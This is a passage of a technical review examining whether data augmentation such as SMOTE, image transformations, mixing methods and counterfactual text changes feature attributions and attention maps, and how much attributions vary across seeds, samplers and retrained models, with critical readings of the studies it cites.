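Here $r$ is the real share of the rare class divided by its share in the training data, and $s$ is the same ratio for the common class. On the loan data, 30% of applicants were bad risks, and SMOTE raised that share to 50% in the training data, so $r = 0.6$ and $s = 1.4$. A predicted risk of 50% then becomes 30%.

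When Liu tried this formula on gradient-boosting models after SMOTE, the mean error rose from 0.090 to 0.096, whereas a correction learned from held-out cases reduced it to 0.026. Liu attributes the formula's failure to SMOTE changing what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. If so, SMOTE altered more than the probability scale, which casts doubt on the conclusion that the feature structure was intact. But the formula may also have failed because the models already had an error of 0.082 before SMOTE, and a formula for class proportions can't correct an error that class proportions did not cause.

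The correlation of 0.96 comes from one data set and one algorithm, and Liu describes it as an initial check. Although the calibration experiments used ten seeds, the attribution comparison has no baseline from models retrained on the original data. The augmentation was mild, since balancing the loan data takes only four synthetic rows for every ten real ones.

Close agreement may be the normal result for SMOTE. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of the method and its variants, concludes that much of the effect of synthetic oversampling comes from a shift in the decision threshold. Moving a threshold changes which applicants the model flags but not the ranking of features. To the extent that SMOTE works this way, we should expect a stable ranking, and it is weak evidence about the quality of the synthetic rows.

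SMOTE can also change how a model ranks patients, rather than just shift all their scores equally. In the dengue study, Yilmaz and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression with and without SMOTE. SMOTE worsened the Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, from 0.194 to 0.310. It also lowered the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, from 0.655 to 0.608. Adding a constant to every patient's score would have left the AUROC unchanged, so the ranking must have changed. The tree-based models' Brier scores barely changed.

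### Changes among the leading features

SMOTE had a more visible effect on attributions in an earlier study of intensive-care patients. In *Synthesizing Electronic Health Records for Predictive Models in Low-Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)*, Ghosheh, Thwaites and Zhu (2023) used data on 364 patients in Vietnam to predict who would acquire an infection in hospital. They trained random forests on the original data, on SMOTE-balanced data, and on synthetic patients alone, then computed SHAP values on the test set. The top five features were as follows.

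| Rank | Original data | After SMOTE | 10,000 synthetic patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age over 60 | Sepsis | Age over 60 |
| 2 | Female sex | Local infection | Tetanus |
| 3 | Tetanus | Tetanus | Age 45–60 |
| 4 | Sepsis | Dengue | Age 16–45 |
| 5 | Chronic liver disease | Age over 60 | Female sex |

The SMOTE model and the synthetic-only model each share three of their top five features with the original model, a top-5 overlap of 0.6. The original model's top feature stayed first in the synthetic-only model but fell to fifth in the SMOTE model.

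The original ranking may not be worth preserving, because the original forest barely beat guessing. Its AUROC was 0.528, compared with 0.577 after SMOTE and 0.610 for the best synthetic-only forest. A model that has learned so little may well rank its features differently if trained with a different seed, so the disagreement between rankings is weak evidence that SMOTE led the model away from sound evidence.

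A high overall correlation can also hide changes among the top-ranked features. *A novel pipeline for realistic synthetic longitudinal EHR data generation* compares models trained on real health records with models trained on synthetic ones, so it tests replacement rather than augmentation. The SHAP rankings correlated at 0.65, 0.73 and 0.97 on three data sets. On the data set with the 0.97 correlation, the facility that treated the patient still rose from fifth place to second.

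The amount of synthetic data also matters. Lötsch, Himmelspach and Kringel (2025), in *Dimensionality-modulated generative AI for safe biomedical dataset augmentation*, used a generator based on a self-organising map, a grid of artificial neurons that learns which rows lie close together. They then applied Boruta, a selection procedure that keeps a variable only if it is more useful to a random forest than shuffled copies of the variables. Over repeated runs, they counted how often Boruta selected each variable and compared the counts with the variables' p-values. A strongly negative Kendall correlation between the two means that Boruta most often selected the variables with the clearest statistical differences between groups.

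| Data set | Original data | One synthetic row per real row | Five synthetic rows per real row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse lipids | −0.74 | −0.66 | 0.00 |
| Gallstones | −0.58 | −0.59 | 0.02 |
| Cancer genes | −0.62 | −0.60 | −0.47 |
| Indian liver patients | −0.85 | −0.34 | not computable |

In the mouse data, which came from only 26 animals, adding one synthetic row per real row left the relationship largely intact, but adding five removed it. The relationship persisted better under heavy augmentation in the cancer data. In the liver data, the correlation was no longer significant even with one synthetic row per real row. Lötsch and colleagues recommend moderate augmentation for five of their six biomedical data sets and none for the liver data.

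They attribute the loss to synthetic data amplifying chance differences. For example, a variable might differ slightly between two groups of 13 animals, with a p-value of 0.33. If the synthetic rows merely repeated the real ones five times over, the p-value would fall to about 0.01 without any new information about the animals. In an artificial data set with no real differences between its groups, adding one synthetic row per real row produced no false selections beyond the study's error threshold, but adding five produced two.

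Lötsch and colleagues' result shows that after heavy augmentation, a random forest's choice of features can stop reflecting the differences in the real data. To detect this, they add a shuffled copy of every variable before generating new rows. If the procedure starts to select shuffled copies about as often as real variables, the researcher has generated too much data. They did not compare the attributions of two prediction models, and they stress that statistical significance is different from predictive value, so their result can't show that a model trained on the enlarged data would predict badly.

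Tyrovolas and colleagues control the synthetic data directly by rejecting rows that disturb the feature ranking too much. On 20 unbalanced tables, their method preserved feature importance and the consistency of explanations at least as well as the alternatives in most cases. However, they compute the ranking from the data rather than from a trained model, scoring each column separately by how much its values differ between classes relative to how much they vary within each class. A trained model also uses combinations of columns, so its ranking can change even if this one does not.

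*Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* instead checks whether SMOTE's synthetic rows resemble real ones, column by column and in a two-dimensional projection. These checks can detect unrealistic rows, but they don't show whether training on the synthetic rows changed what the model relies on. The paper then reports SHAP values from a single run with a fixed seed. Fixing the seed makes the ranking reproducible, but one run can't show how much the ranking would vary with another seed.

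### Stability within each model

Some of these studies also run a one-model comparison before and after augmentation. Văduva and colleagues do so with their CIES index. For an input $x$ with attributions $\phi_j(x)$, they make 20 copies with about 3% random noise in the numerical features. They then calculate how far each copy's attributions differ from the original ones:

$$D(x,x') = \sum_j w_j\,\big|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x')\big|, \qquad w_j = \frac{1/r_j}{\sum_i 1/r_i} .$$

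Here $r_j$ is the feature's rank by absolute attribution, so the top feature has twice the weight of the second and three times that of the third. With $\bar D$ as the average over the 20 copies, the index is

$$\mathrm{CIES}(x) = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\bar D}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right).$$

For example, suppose an explanation has a score of 2 for overtime and 1 for income. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the denominator is 5/3. If noise changes the overtime score by 0.3 and the income score by 0.1 on average, CIES is 0.86. If the changes are swapped, CIES is 0.90, because the larger change affects the less important feature.

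Văduva and colleagues averaged CIES over 100 test cases for each model. On a table of 1,470 employees, 16% of whom had left their jobs, SMOTE raised a random forest's F1 from 0.172 to 0.333 but lowered its CIES from 0.943 to 0.770 (0.936 and 0.772 in the paper's results table). LightGBM's CIES fell from 0.931 to 0.690. On a table of telecom customers, the random forest's CIES hardly changed, from 0.961 to 0.962, but explanations for LightGBM and CatBoost became somewhat less stable. They concluded that oversampling can improve predictions while making explanations less credible, depending on the data and the algorithm.

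CIES compares each model only with itself, so two models could both score 1 while using entirely different columns. CIES can also drop while the average ranking stays the same.

The drop for the employee data may also be partly due to how little the original forest had learned. The test set contained about 47 people who had left, and the reported accuracy and F1 imply that the original forest identified 5 of them and the SMOTE forest 11. A forest that predicts "stay" for nearly everyone may have stable explanations because its output barely changes with the inputs. Văduva and colleagues found some support for this link, as a random forest's CIES had an average correlation of 0.72 with the stability of its predicted probability across test cases.

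Wang and colleagues used a similar test as their second measure. They randomly changed a few of a mother's answers and computed the cosine similarity between the contributions before and after. The results ranged from 0.929 to 0.968 across all synthesizers and ratios, which they describe as consistently high. But each answer had only a 5–8% chance of changing. If the 20 answers changed independently, between 19% and 36% of the altered questionnaires would have been identical to the originals. In an Explainable Boosting Machine, changing one answer also leaves the separate contributions of the others unchanged. High similarity was therefore almost guaranteed. Wang and colleagues give no value for the model without synthetic data, so we can't tell from these figures whether augmentation made explanations more or less stable.

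### From a stable ranking to biology

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew a much stronger conclusion from stable attributions in *A multidimensional clinical prediction model for early screening of recurrent spontaneous abortion*. They used 14 clinical features to distinguish 181 patients with recurrent miscarriage from 104 healthy controls. SMOTE enlarged the data from 285 to 362 rows. The AUROC rose from 0.926 to 0.927, and the share of patients the model identified from 80.4% to 84.0%. They write that a small generalisation gap and stable SHAP rankings confirmed that the model "captures intrinsic biological patterns without overfitting to synthetic artifacts".

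The ranking is not enough to support that conclusion, partly because the article doesn't measure how much agreement to expect. It reports a Kendall's W of 0.95 for the stability of SHAP rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical. But this figure compares five cross-validation folds with one another, not the models with and without SMOTE, and any two of those folds share three quarters of their training data. The augmentation was also not a severe test, because SMOTE added 77 rows, all of them synthetic controls, and no new patients.

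The inference also assumes that the SHAP values are faithful in both models. Chen and colleagues estimated them with KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, and used each fold's full training data as the reference. If those data included the synthetic controls, the reference changed along with the model.

Even a faithful and stable ranking would describe the model, not the causes of miscarriage. All the women came from one hospital, and the researchers chose controls with no autoimmune or endocrine disorders. Two of the six leading features are autoantibodies, which are often raised in autoimmune disease, so the choice of controls alone could explain part of the difference between the groups. SMOTE's interpolated controls would preserve that difference, so the ranking could stay the same after augmentation even if the antibodies had nothing to do with miscarriage.

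## Studies on images and text: attribution maps with and without augmentation

Researchers who study images compare attribution maps picture by picture instead of computing one feature ranking for the whole data set, because the same pixel may show sky in one photograph and fur in the next. They have found larger changes after augmentation than most studies of tabular data did. However, augmentation can change a map even if the model still relies on the same parts of ordinary photographs, and few of the image studies rule this out.

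### Grad-CAM maps after seven kinds of augmentation

Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025), in *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps*, aimed to compare maps automatically across a whole test set. They used CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network. They trained one baseline model on 45,000 photographs. For each of seven augmentations, they added one altered copy of every photograph and trained three models, each with a different random seed, on the resulting 90,000 images. The augmentations were affine transformations (rotating, shifting, scaling and shearing), elastic distortion, random cropping, blurring, colour jitter, colour-channel equalisation and CutMix. All the models started from the same initial weights.

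The design builds on *Explaining the Effect of Data Augmentation on Image Classification Tasks* by Tang, Sharma and Zhang (2020), who compared maps for five augmentations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained only one model per augmentation, so random variation between training runs could be mistaken for an effect of the augmentation. Dorneles and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over three models, and also used harder images and more measures of similarity.

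For each of 10,000 test photographs, they computed a Grad-CAM map for the class that each model predicted, and compared the augmented models' maps with the baseline's. Besides Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, they used the mean absolute and mean squared differences between pixels, and an overlap rate. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of highest-scoring pixels in the two maps, the overlap rate is

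$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

They calculated it for the top 20%, 10% and 5% of pixels. An eighth measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the models' predicted class probabilities instead of their maps.

All seven augmentations improved accuracy, and the augmented models' class probabilities usually stayed close to the baseline's. The attribution maps changed much more. Their median Pearson and Spearman correlations with the baseline maps were below 0.5 for every augmentation, and many photographs had negative correlations. Dorneles and colleagues suggest that the layers after the last convolutional layer can produce similar predictions from different maps.

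These correlations are lower than the 0.96 that Liu found for SMOTE on loan data, but Liu averaged each feature's importance over the whole data set before comparing, which makes the values more stable. A map of a single photograph isn't averaged in this way.

The overlap rate fell as the threshold tightened from 20% to 5%, which Dorneles and colleagues take as confirming that augmented models use different parts of the image when only the most important pixels count. Part of that fall comes from the threshold itself, because the expected overlap between two unrelated maps also falls, from about 0.11 for the top 20% of pixels to 0.05 for the top 10% and 0.03 for the top 5%. Grad-CAM's coarseness adds to the effect. For images of the size they used, the network's last grid has 7 by 7 cells, so the top 5% of pixels cover about as much area as two or three cells. If the peak moves by one cell,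 most of the overlap can disappear.

The study also lacks a second baseline model trained with a different seed, so a median correlation below 0.5 might reflect a large effect of augmentation or be roughly what changing the seed alone would produce.

The augmented models also had more training. All models ran for 30 passes through their data, but the augmented sets were twice as large, so a full run took about 84,000 weight updates instead of 42,000. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) found that training length alone can change maps. Chou trained 522 vision transformers, a different type of image network, for between 30 and 300 passes through ImageNet, a data set of over a million photographs. Models trained for longer had sparser maps, whatever range of crop sizes they had trained on. We can't infer from this how large the effect is in EfficientNet-B0, but training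 the baseline on two unaltered copies of each photograph would have made the comparison fairer.

Dorneles and colleagues then checked, for each measure, whether two augmentations changed the maps of the same photographs by similar amounts. They counted how often each of the 21 pairs was among the four most or least correlated. The effects of CutMix, affine transformations and colour jitter tended to correlate, as did those of blurring and elastic distortion, while equalisation may form a group of its own. The researchers call these groups "impact profiles". The pair of blurring and CutMix was among the four least correlated on all eight measures.

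The evidence for the profiles is weak. For the mean absolute difference, the correlations between augmentations ranged only from 0.58 to 0.67. Comparing every augmented model with the same baseline model also tends to make all the correlations positive. If the baseline produced an odd map for a photograph of a frog, every augmented model would differ from it on that photograph, even if the augmentations had no effect in common.

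### Mixed images and less faithful maps

Even with a retrained baseline, a changed map would be hard to interpret if the attribution method described one model less faithfully than the other. *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Won, Bae and Kim, 2023) found signs of this problem for augmentations that combine images. The study tested Mixup, CutMix and three related methods: SaliencyMix, which pastes in the most eye-catching region of another image; RecursiveMix, which reuses images that it has already mixed; and PixMix, which blends a photograph with patterns such as fractals but keeps the photograph's label. Won, Bae and Kim trained their own networks for CIFAR-10 and used networks released by each augmentation's inventors for ImageNet.

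They explained every network with five methods: Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and IBA. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative signals as it moves back through the network. IBA adds noise inside the network to find regions the prediction doesn't need.

One test measures the share of a map's total score that falls inside a box people drew around the object. On ImageNet, the average over the five attribution methods was 0.559 without mixing and between 0.476 and 0.530 with it. Much of the drop comes from guided backpropagation, whose share fell from 0.651 to 0.403 under Mixup. Without that method, the average fell only from 0.536 to 0.511 under Mixup. The test also measures plausibility more than faithfulness. If a network recognises boats partly by the water around them,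 a faithful map should extend outside the box.

Won and colleagues measured faithfulness by deletion. They divided each image into small squares, replaced the squares with a constant colour, starting with the least important according to the map, and recorded the model's score at each step. If the map is right, the score should stay high until late in the process. They used the area under the curve of these scores as the measure of faithfulness.

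This works for comparing two attribution methods on one model. With two models, the score may stay high because the map is faithful or because the model is robust to missing squares. Networks trained on mixed images tend to be more robust. Won and colleagues therefore also removed squares in random order, without using a map, and subtracted that result. The table shows their results for Grad-CAM on ImageNet.

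| Training | Least important first | Random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 73.56 | 16.00 | 57.55 |
| Mixup | 74.78 | 18.69 | 56.09 |
| CutMix | 68.39 | 19.23 | 49.16 |
| SaliencyMix | 67.78 | 20.49 | 47.29 |
| RecursiveMix | 76.87 | 21.16 | 55.71 |
| PixMix | 79.43 | 27.22 | 52.21 |

By ordinary deletion, PixMix has the most faithful maps. After the subtraction it drops to fourth, and the network trained without mixing comes first.

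Won and colleagues report a correlation of 0.869 on ImageNet between ordinary deletion scores and scores for random deletion, so ordinary deletion partly measures robustness to occlusion. That figure appears to be based on an error, because they list an average deletion score of 63.14 for the network without mixing, but its five scores average 68.14. With the corrected value, the correlation is about 0.75, which is still strong but comes from only six networks. They report a correlation of 0.512 on CIFAR-10.

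After the subtraction, the CIFAR-10 network trained without mixing had the highest average score across the five attribution methods, 27.53, followed by PixMix with 24.26. Mixup had the lowest, 12.15. The differences were smaller on ImageNet, where only RecursiveMix scored higher than the network without mixing (52.63 against 52.13), and that difference was not statistically significant. The significance tests account for variation between images but not between training runs.

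Mixup mixes both images and labels, so Won and colleagues trained some models with only the images mixed and others with only the labels mixed. In the image-only version, each mixture kept the label of the image that contributed more.

| What the training mixed | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.53 | 52.13 |
| Images only | 18.95 | 51.11 |
| Labels only | 13.43 | 45.66 |
| Images and labels (Mixup) | 12.15 | 49.76 |

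On both data sets, mixing the labels did more damage than mixing the images. Label smoothing, which spreads part of each label's weight from the correct class equally across all classes, had a similar effect without any mixing. As the amount of smoothing rose from 0 to 0.5, the CIFAR-10 score fell from 27.53 to 11.56.

Some of this decline may be a matter of scale. With ten classes and smoothing of 0.5, training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 0.55 instead of 1. If the deletion curves use raw probabilities, both curves and the gap between them shrink. That alone could reduce 27.53 to about 15. But it can't explain Grad-CAM's fall to 0.14, which means that its maps identified unimportant squares no better than chance.

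If these results hold for other networks, Grad-CAM describes a model with different accuracy before and after Mixup. A developer who compares the maps may then see differences even where the model still relies on the same evidence. Label mixing can't explain the changes that Dorneles and colleagues saw, however, because their version of CutMix gives the mixed image the label of only one of its source images.

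### When augmentation makes masked and noisy images familiar

Robustness to occlusion can distort attributions as well as the tests of them. Occlusion, LIME and many versions of SHAP run the model on altered inputs, such as photographs with grey patches. The original model's training data may have contained no grey patches, while the augmented model's may have contained thousands. The two models can then give the same outputs on every natural photograph but different outputs on the patched ones. Because these methods compute attributions from the outputs on patched photographs, they give different attributions for the two models.

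Here is an invented example with a photograph of a dog on grass.

| Probability of "dog" | Original model | Augmented model |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph intact | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Grey patch over the grass | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Grey patch over the face | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Occlusion gives the grass a score of 0.20 in the original model and 0 in the augmented one. This difference can appear even if augmentation did not change how much the model relies on the grass. Suppose that replacing the grass with sand or snow leaves both models' outputs at 0.90, so neither relies on it. The original model's output fell by 0.20 because any grey patch lowers it by that amount, including one that covers the face. Subtracting this effect gives the face a score of 0.40 in both models.

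The same mechanism can hide a real change. If the augmented model had begun to rely on grass, so that covering the grass lowered the model's output by 0.20, its score for the grass would match the original model's, and the developer would miss the change.

In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) set random pixels and small squares to zero in some training images, so that the network would already have been trained on masked images when they later used masking to test attributions. In the test, they masked pixels from most to least important and then in the reverse order, and measured faithfulness by the area between the two curves. The results below are for a network trained on Food101, a set of food photographs.

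| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, with signs | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient times input, with signs | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

After ordinary training, squared SmoothGrad, which squares each gradient before averaging, looked nearly three times as faithful as integrated gradients, but after training with masks it looked less than half as faithful.

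The curves suggest why. Pixels with negative attributions count as evidence against the predicted class, so masking them should raise the class score. It did in the network trained with masks, but in the ordinary network the score fell from the start, and Brocki and Chung suspect that the masks themselves disturbed it. Random masking also did less damage to the network trained with masks. But Brocki and Chung recomputed the attributions for each network, so the table combines changes in the maps with changes in the response to masks. The network trained with masks was also less accurate, at 81.5% compared with 83.5%.

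In contrast to their result, Won and colleagues found that mixing images usually made attribution maps less faithful. Whether augmentation makes attributions better or worse evidently depends partly on the type of augmentation.

Methods that add noise have a similar problem. SmoothGrad computes gradients at noisy copies of an image, which resemble the training images if the network was trained with noise. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, fine-tuned a network on ImageNet photographs with random noise and random changes in brightness. Its SmoothGrad maps became visibly worse, and they attribute this to the network learning to ignore the noise. They support this with one figure of example maps and no measurements, and leave a fuller analysis to later work. Since they also varied the brightness, noise may not be the only cause.

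Augmentation that varies brightness could affect integrated gradients in the same way. When the reference $x'$ is a black image, the path from $x'$ to $x$ consists of darkened copies of the photograph. The augmentation trains the model on similar darkened images, so the gradients along the path may change even if the model treats normally lit photographs as before.

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its prediction when images contain small changes designed to mislead it. According to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), this makes gradient maps sparser and steadier when the input is noisy. A developer could mistake the sparser map for evidence that the model now uses fewer parts of the image.

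Some changes in attribution maps may still reflect a change in what the model relies on, rather than a side effect of masking or noise. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* analyses how a two-layer convolutional network learns, and finds that augmentation can alter the relative importance of features, in particular by helping the network pick up informative features that are hard to learn.

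A simple check is to apply the same random masks or noise to both models' inputs, as Won and colleagues did with random deletion. If one model's output falls much further than the other's, their masking-based attributions are not directly comparable. Replacing a region with other natural content, such as grass with sand, avoids much of this problem. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient use only the unaltered photograph, so unfamiliar masks can't affect their scores, although other effects of training can.

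### Maps that should move with the object

An attribution map should move with an object that moves, and stay where it is if only the colours change. Tětková and Hansen (2023) tested this on ImageNet photographs in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, and asked whether training with augmentation helps. They changed the brightness, hue and saturation of the photographs, and rotated, shifted and rescaled them. The changes were small, such as rotations of up to 18 degrees and shifts of up to 6%.

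For each change, they correlated the new map with the original one, after moving the original map in the same way where necessary. They then compared how fast this correlation and the predicted probability of the correct class fell. A score of 1 means the map was as stable as the prediction. The table shows some of their results for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed at each layer.

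| Attribution method | Brightness | Hue | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.127 | 0.246 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.209 | 0.327 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.819 | 0.875 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (one version) | 0.923 | 1.053 | 0.796 | 0.792 |

The maps moved with the image less reliably than they stayed the same under colour changes. All the methods explained the same network on the same photographs, so the gap between the rotation scores of 0.127 and 0.819 must come from the methods.

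A stable map may still be a poor explanation. Guided backpropagation was among the most stable methods, but it scored low when Tětková and Hansen blacked out the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the prediction fell. They cite earlier work that found the method partly reconstructs the image and depends little on the network. Such a method can keep highlighting a dog as its position in the image changes without showing whether the network uses the dog. The method does depend somewhat on the network, though, since Won and colleagues found a large drop after Mixup.

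To test the effect of training, Tětková and Hansen compared a ResNet50 with "full" augmentation to one with "limited" augmentation. Both networks trained on random crops, mirrored images, images with erased regions, Mixup and CutMix. The "full" network added only TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen alteration, such as a rotation or a change of colour, to each image. The two reached similar accuracy, 79.9% and 80.3%, and the stability of their maps hardly differed. Tětková and Hansen concluded that training with augmentation does not reduce the problem, but because they included no network trained without augmentation, their experiment shows only that adding one more augmentation to several others made little difference.

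These results make one view of a photograph a weak basis for comparing two models. If rotating a picture by a few degrees changes a gradient map a lot, the similarity between the original and augmented models' maps may also depend on the camera angle. Averaging the similarity over several slightly shifted or rotated copies of the photograph would reduce this dependence.

### Attention in two models that disagree

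Text has no counterpart to rotating a photograph, and researchers often inspect attention instead of computing attributions. Attention weights control how much each word in a language model draws on each other word. In *Stance Detection in Prediction Markets*, Mbrice (2026) used them to examine models trained with and without counterfactual examples. The data were 2,229 comments from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Only 8.7% of the comments opposed the outcome being bet on, so Mbrice had a language model rewrite favourable comments as opposing ones. For example, "Kim dong-yeon still strong candidate" became "Kim dong-yeon overrated tbh". Mbrice also replaced names with the word "ENTITY" to prevent the classifier from associating a person with favourable comments, as the toy classifier had learned to do with Meridian.

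The effect depended on the task. With three classes (for, against and neutral) and no information about the bet, adding 108 synthetic comments raised F1 for opposing comments from 0.10 to 0.24. With two classes and the market's question placed before each comment, adding 216 synthetic comments lowered the average F1 of the two classes from 0.68 to 0.50. Mbrice suggests that the synthetic comments were longer and more grammatical than real ones, and so misled a model that already worked fairly well.

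To look for an explanation, Mbrice selected test comments on which the baseline and augmented models disagreed and compared the models' attention in the last layer. Mbrice took the attention weights from the start-of-text marker, which feeds the classifier, and averaged them over the layer's 12 heads.

Selecting only comments on which the two models disagree is useful for finding the causes of particular errors. If the augmented model wrongly labels a favourable comment as opposing, and its attention has moved from "strong" to a word common in the synthetic comments, the developer has a hypothesis to test. But the developer can't use these comments to measure how much attention changed overall, because they are the ones where a change is most likely. The selection also excludes comments on which the models agree for different reasons. If the models disagreed on 30 of the 124 comments in the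 two-class test set, the analysis would leave out the other 94, where a change in reliance would be hardest to notice.

Attention is also a weaker guide to reliance than the methods above. By the last layer, the model's representation of each word contains information from the other words, so a high weight on "strong" need not mean that the word itself matters. The weight also does not show whether the word pushed the prediction towards "for" or "against". Averaging over heads can hide a change if one head shifts towards a word while another shifts away from it. Mbrice treats the weights as correlational for this reason.

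The abstract nevertheless describes the attention analysis as "mechanistic support" for all three of the study's main findings, two of which concern augmentation. Mbrice presents attention maps for the same comment with and without the market's question. These may help explain why adding that question improved the classifier, but they don't compare the baseline and augmented models.

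## How much attributions vary when the data stay the same

Few of the studies above included a baseline from retrained models, but other researchers have measured how much attributions vary without augmentation. They found that attributions can differ because of random sampling in the attribution method, randomness in training, or the use of different kinds of models. The differences range from none to almost complete disagreement, depending on the set-up.

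### Two explanations of one model

LIME and most versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so running them twice on the same model and input usually gives different scores. Exact methods such as TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, avoid this. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and got identical scores.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* kept each trained model fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times for every test case, each time using a different random sample of 100 training rows as the reference. Five runs give ten pairs, and the table shows how often the two runs in a pair disagreed for an FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data.

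| Data set | Test cases | Different leading feature | Different set of top three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, where the task is to predict which borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments, the most important feature differed in nearly half the pairs. The paper suggests that many features there have small, similar scores, so a slight sampling error can reorder them. For several types of model on this data set, explanations of confident predictions varied at least as much as explanations of uncertain ones.

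Attributions can vary much more for some individuals than for the typical one. For one German Credit applicant, to whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, loan size ranked anywhere from first to sixth and the number of existing credits from second to eleventh. No two runs gave the same top three. The median applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

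Larger reference samples reduce the variation in attributions, but slowly. The sampling error of an average over $K$ rows shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so using 1,600 reference rows instead of 100 should reduce it to about a quarter. On Give Me Some Credit, this increase in rows lowered the share of pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%.

Replacing the random sample with a few representative points, found by a clustering method called K-Means, made the runs almost identical. But the resulting attributions could be far from the ones the developer wanted to estimate, which use the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data top three in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, against 6% with random samples.

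In a before-and-after comparison, sampling noise affects both explanations and lowers their correlation. Suppose two runs on the same model correlate at $r$, the errors are independent, and the exact attributions of the original and augmented models correlate at $c$. The measured correlation will then be about

$$r \times c .$$

If $r$ is 0.8, two identical models will have a measured correlation of about 0.8, and two models with a true correlation of 0.9 will have a measured correlation of about 0.72. A developer who didn't know $r$ would blame augmentation for the whole shortfall from 1.

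The same paper also fixed the explainer's settings and varied the training seed. On the two smaller data sets, with 392 and 988 rows, changing the training seed generally altered the attributions more than changing the reference sample did. On the two larger data sets, with about 45,000 rows each, the reference sample had the larger effect.

### Two training runs on the same data

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured how retraining changes gradients, which are computed without sampling. For each of five tabular datasets, they trained 500 neural networks that differed only in their random initial weights, and another 500 that were each trained with one example left out. They compared pairs of networks on the same test cases. As a baseline, the last column below gives the correlation between one network's gradients for two different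 cases.

| Data set | Different seeds | One example left out | Different cases, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Seizure | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Adult income | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The networks trained on the seizure data were about 98% accurate, but two networks' gradients for the same case were barely more alike than one network's gradients for two different cases. Black and colleagues also proved that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have arbitrarily different gradients, except close to the boundary between classes. The label depends only on which side of the boundary the score falls, so it does little to constrain the gradient.

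Developers who use the same seed for the original and augmented models to remove random variation still can't be sure that a difference in attributions comes from what the model learned from the new examples. On German Credit, leaving out one of about 800 training examples lowered the correlation to 0.59, and augmentation changes far more of the training data.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, used a classifier to detect differences between explanations. They took the SHAP values of two networks for the same images and trained a logistic regression to tell which network each set of values came from. If its accuracy is $M$, they define the consistency of the two networks' explanations as

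$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5| ,$$

and average this over pairs of networks. Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. For networks trained on handwritten digits with different seeds, the classifier was right 97–98% of the time. Average consistency was 0.33 for networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. It was 0.94 for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose training problem has a single best solution.

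This measure shows whether differences are detectable but not how large they are. Suppose one network gave a corner pixel a score of 0.001 in every image and another gave it 0.002. A classifier could learn to tell the two networks' maps apart perfectly, even if the maps looked the same and ranked the pixels almost identically. A consistency of 0.33 is therefore not comparable with a rank correlation of 0.33.

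Averaging over many inputs usually makes rankings more stable. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a match's goal difference from 17 statistics, such as shots and tackles. They ranked the statistics by average absolute SHAP value and compared the rankings across five seeds.

| Matches explained | Random forest | Neural network |
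|---|---|---|
| Top European leagues | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| One university team | 0.988 | 0.231 |

The same trained networks produced both 0.909 and 0.231. Tsai and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference between elite and university football. The smaller sample may also have contributed, since they averaged over roughly 540 matches from the European leagues but only 17 from the university team. The seed also determined the reference sample for the neural network's SHAP values, so some of the variation in its figures comes from the explainer. An estimate of how much attributions vary across retrained networks, measured on one set of inputs, may not hold for another.

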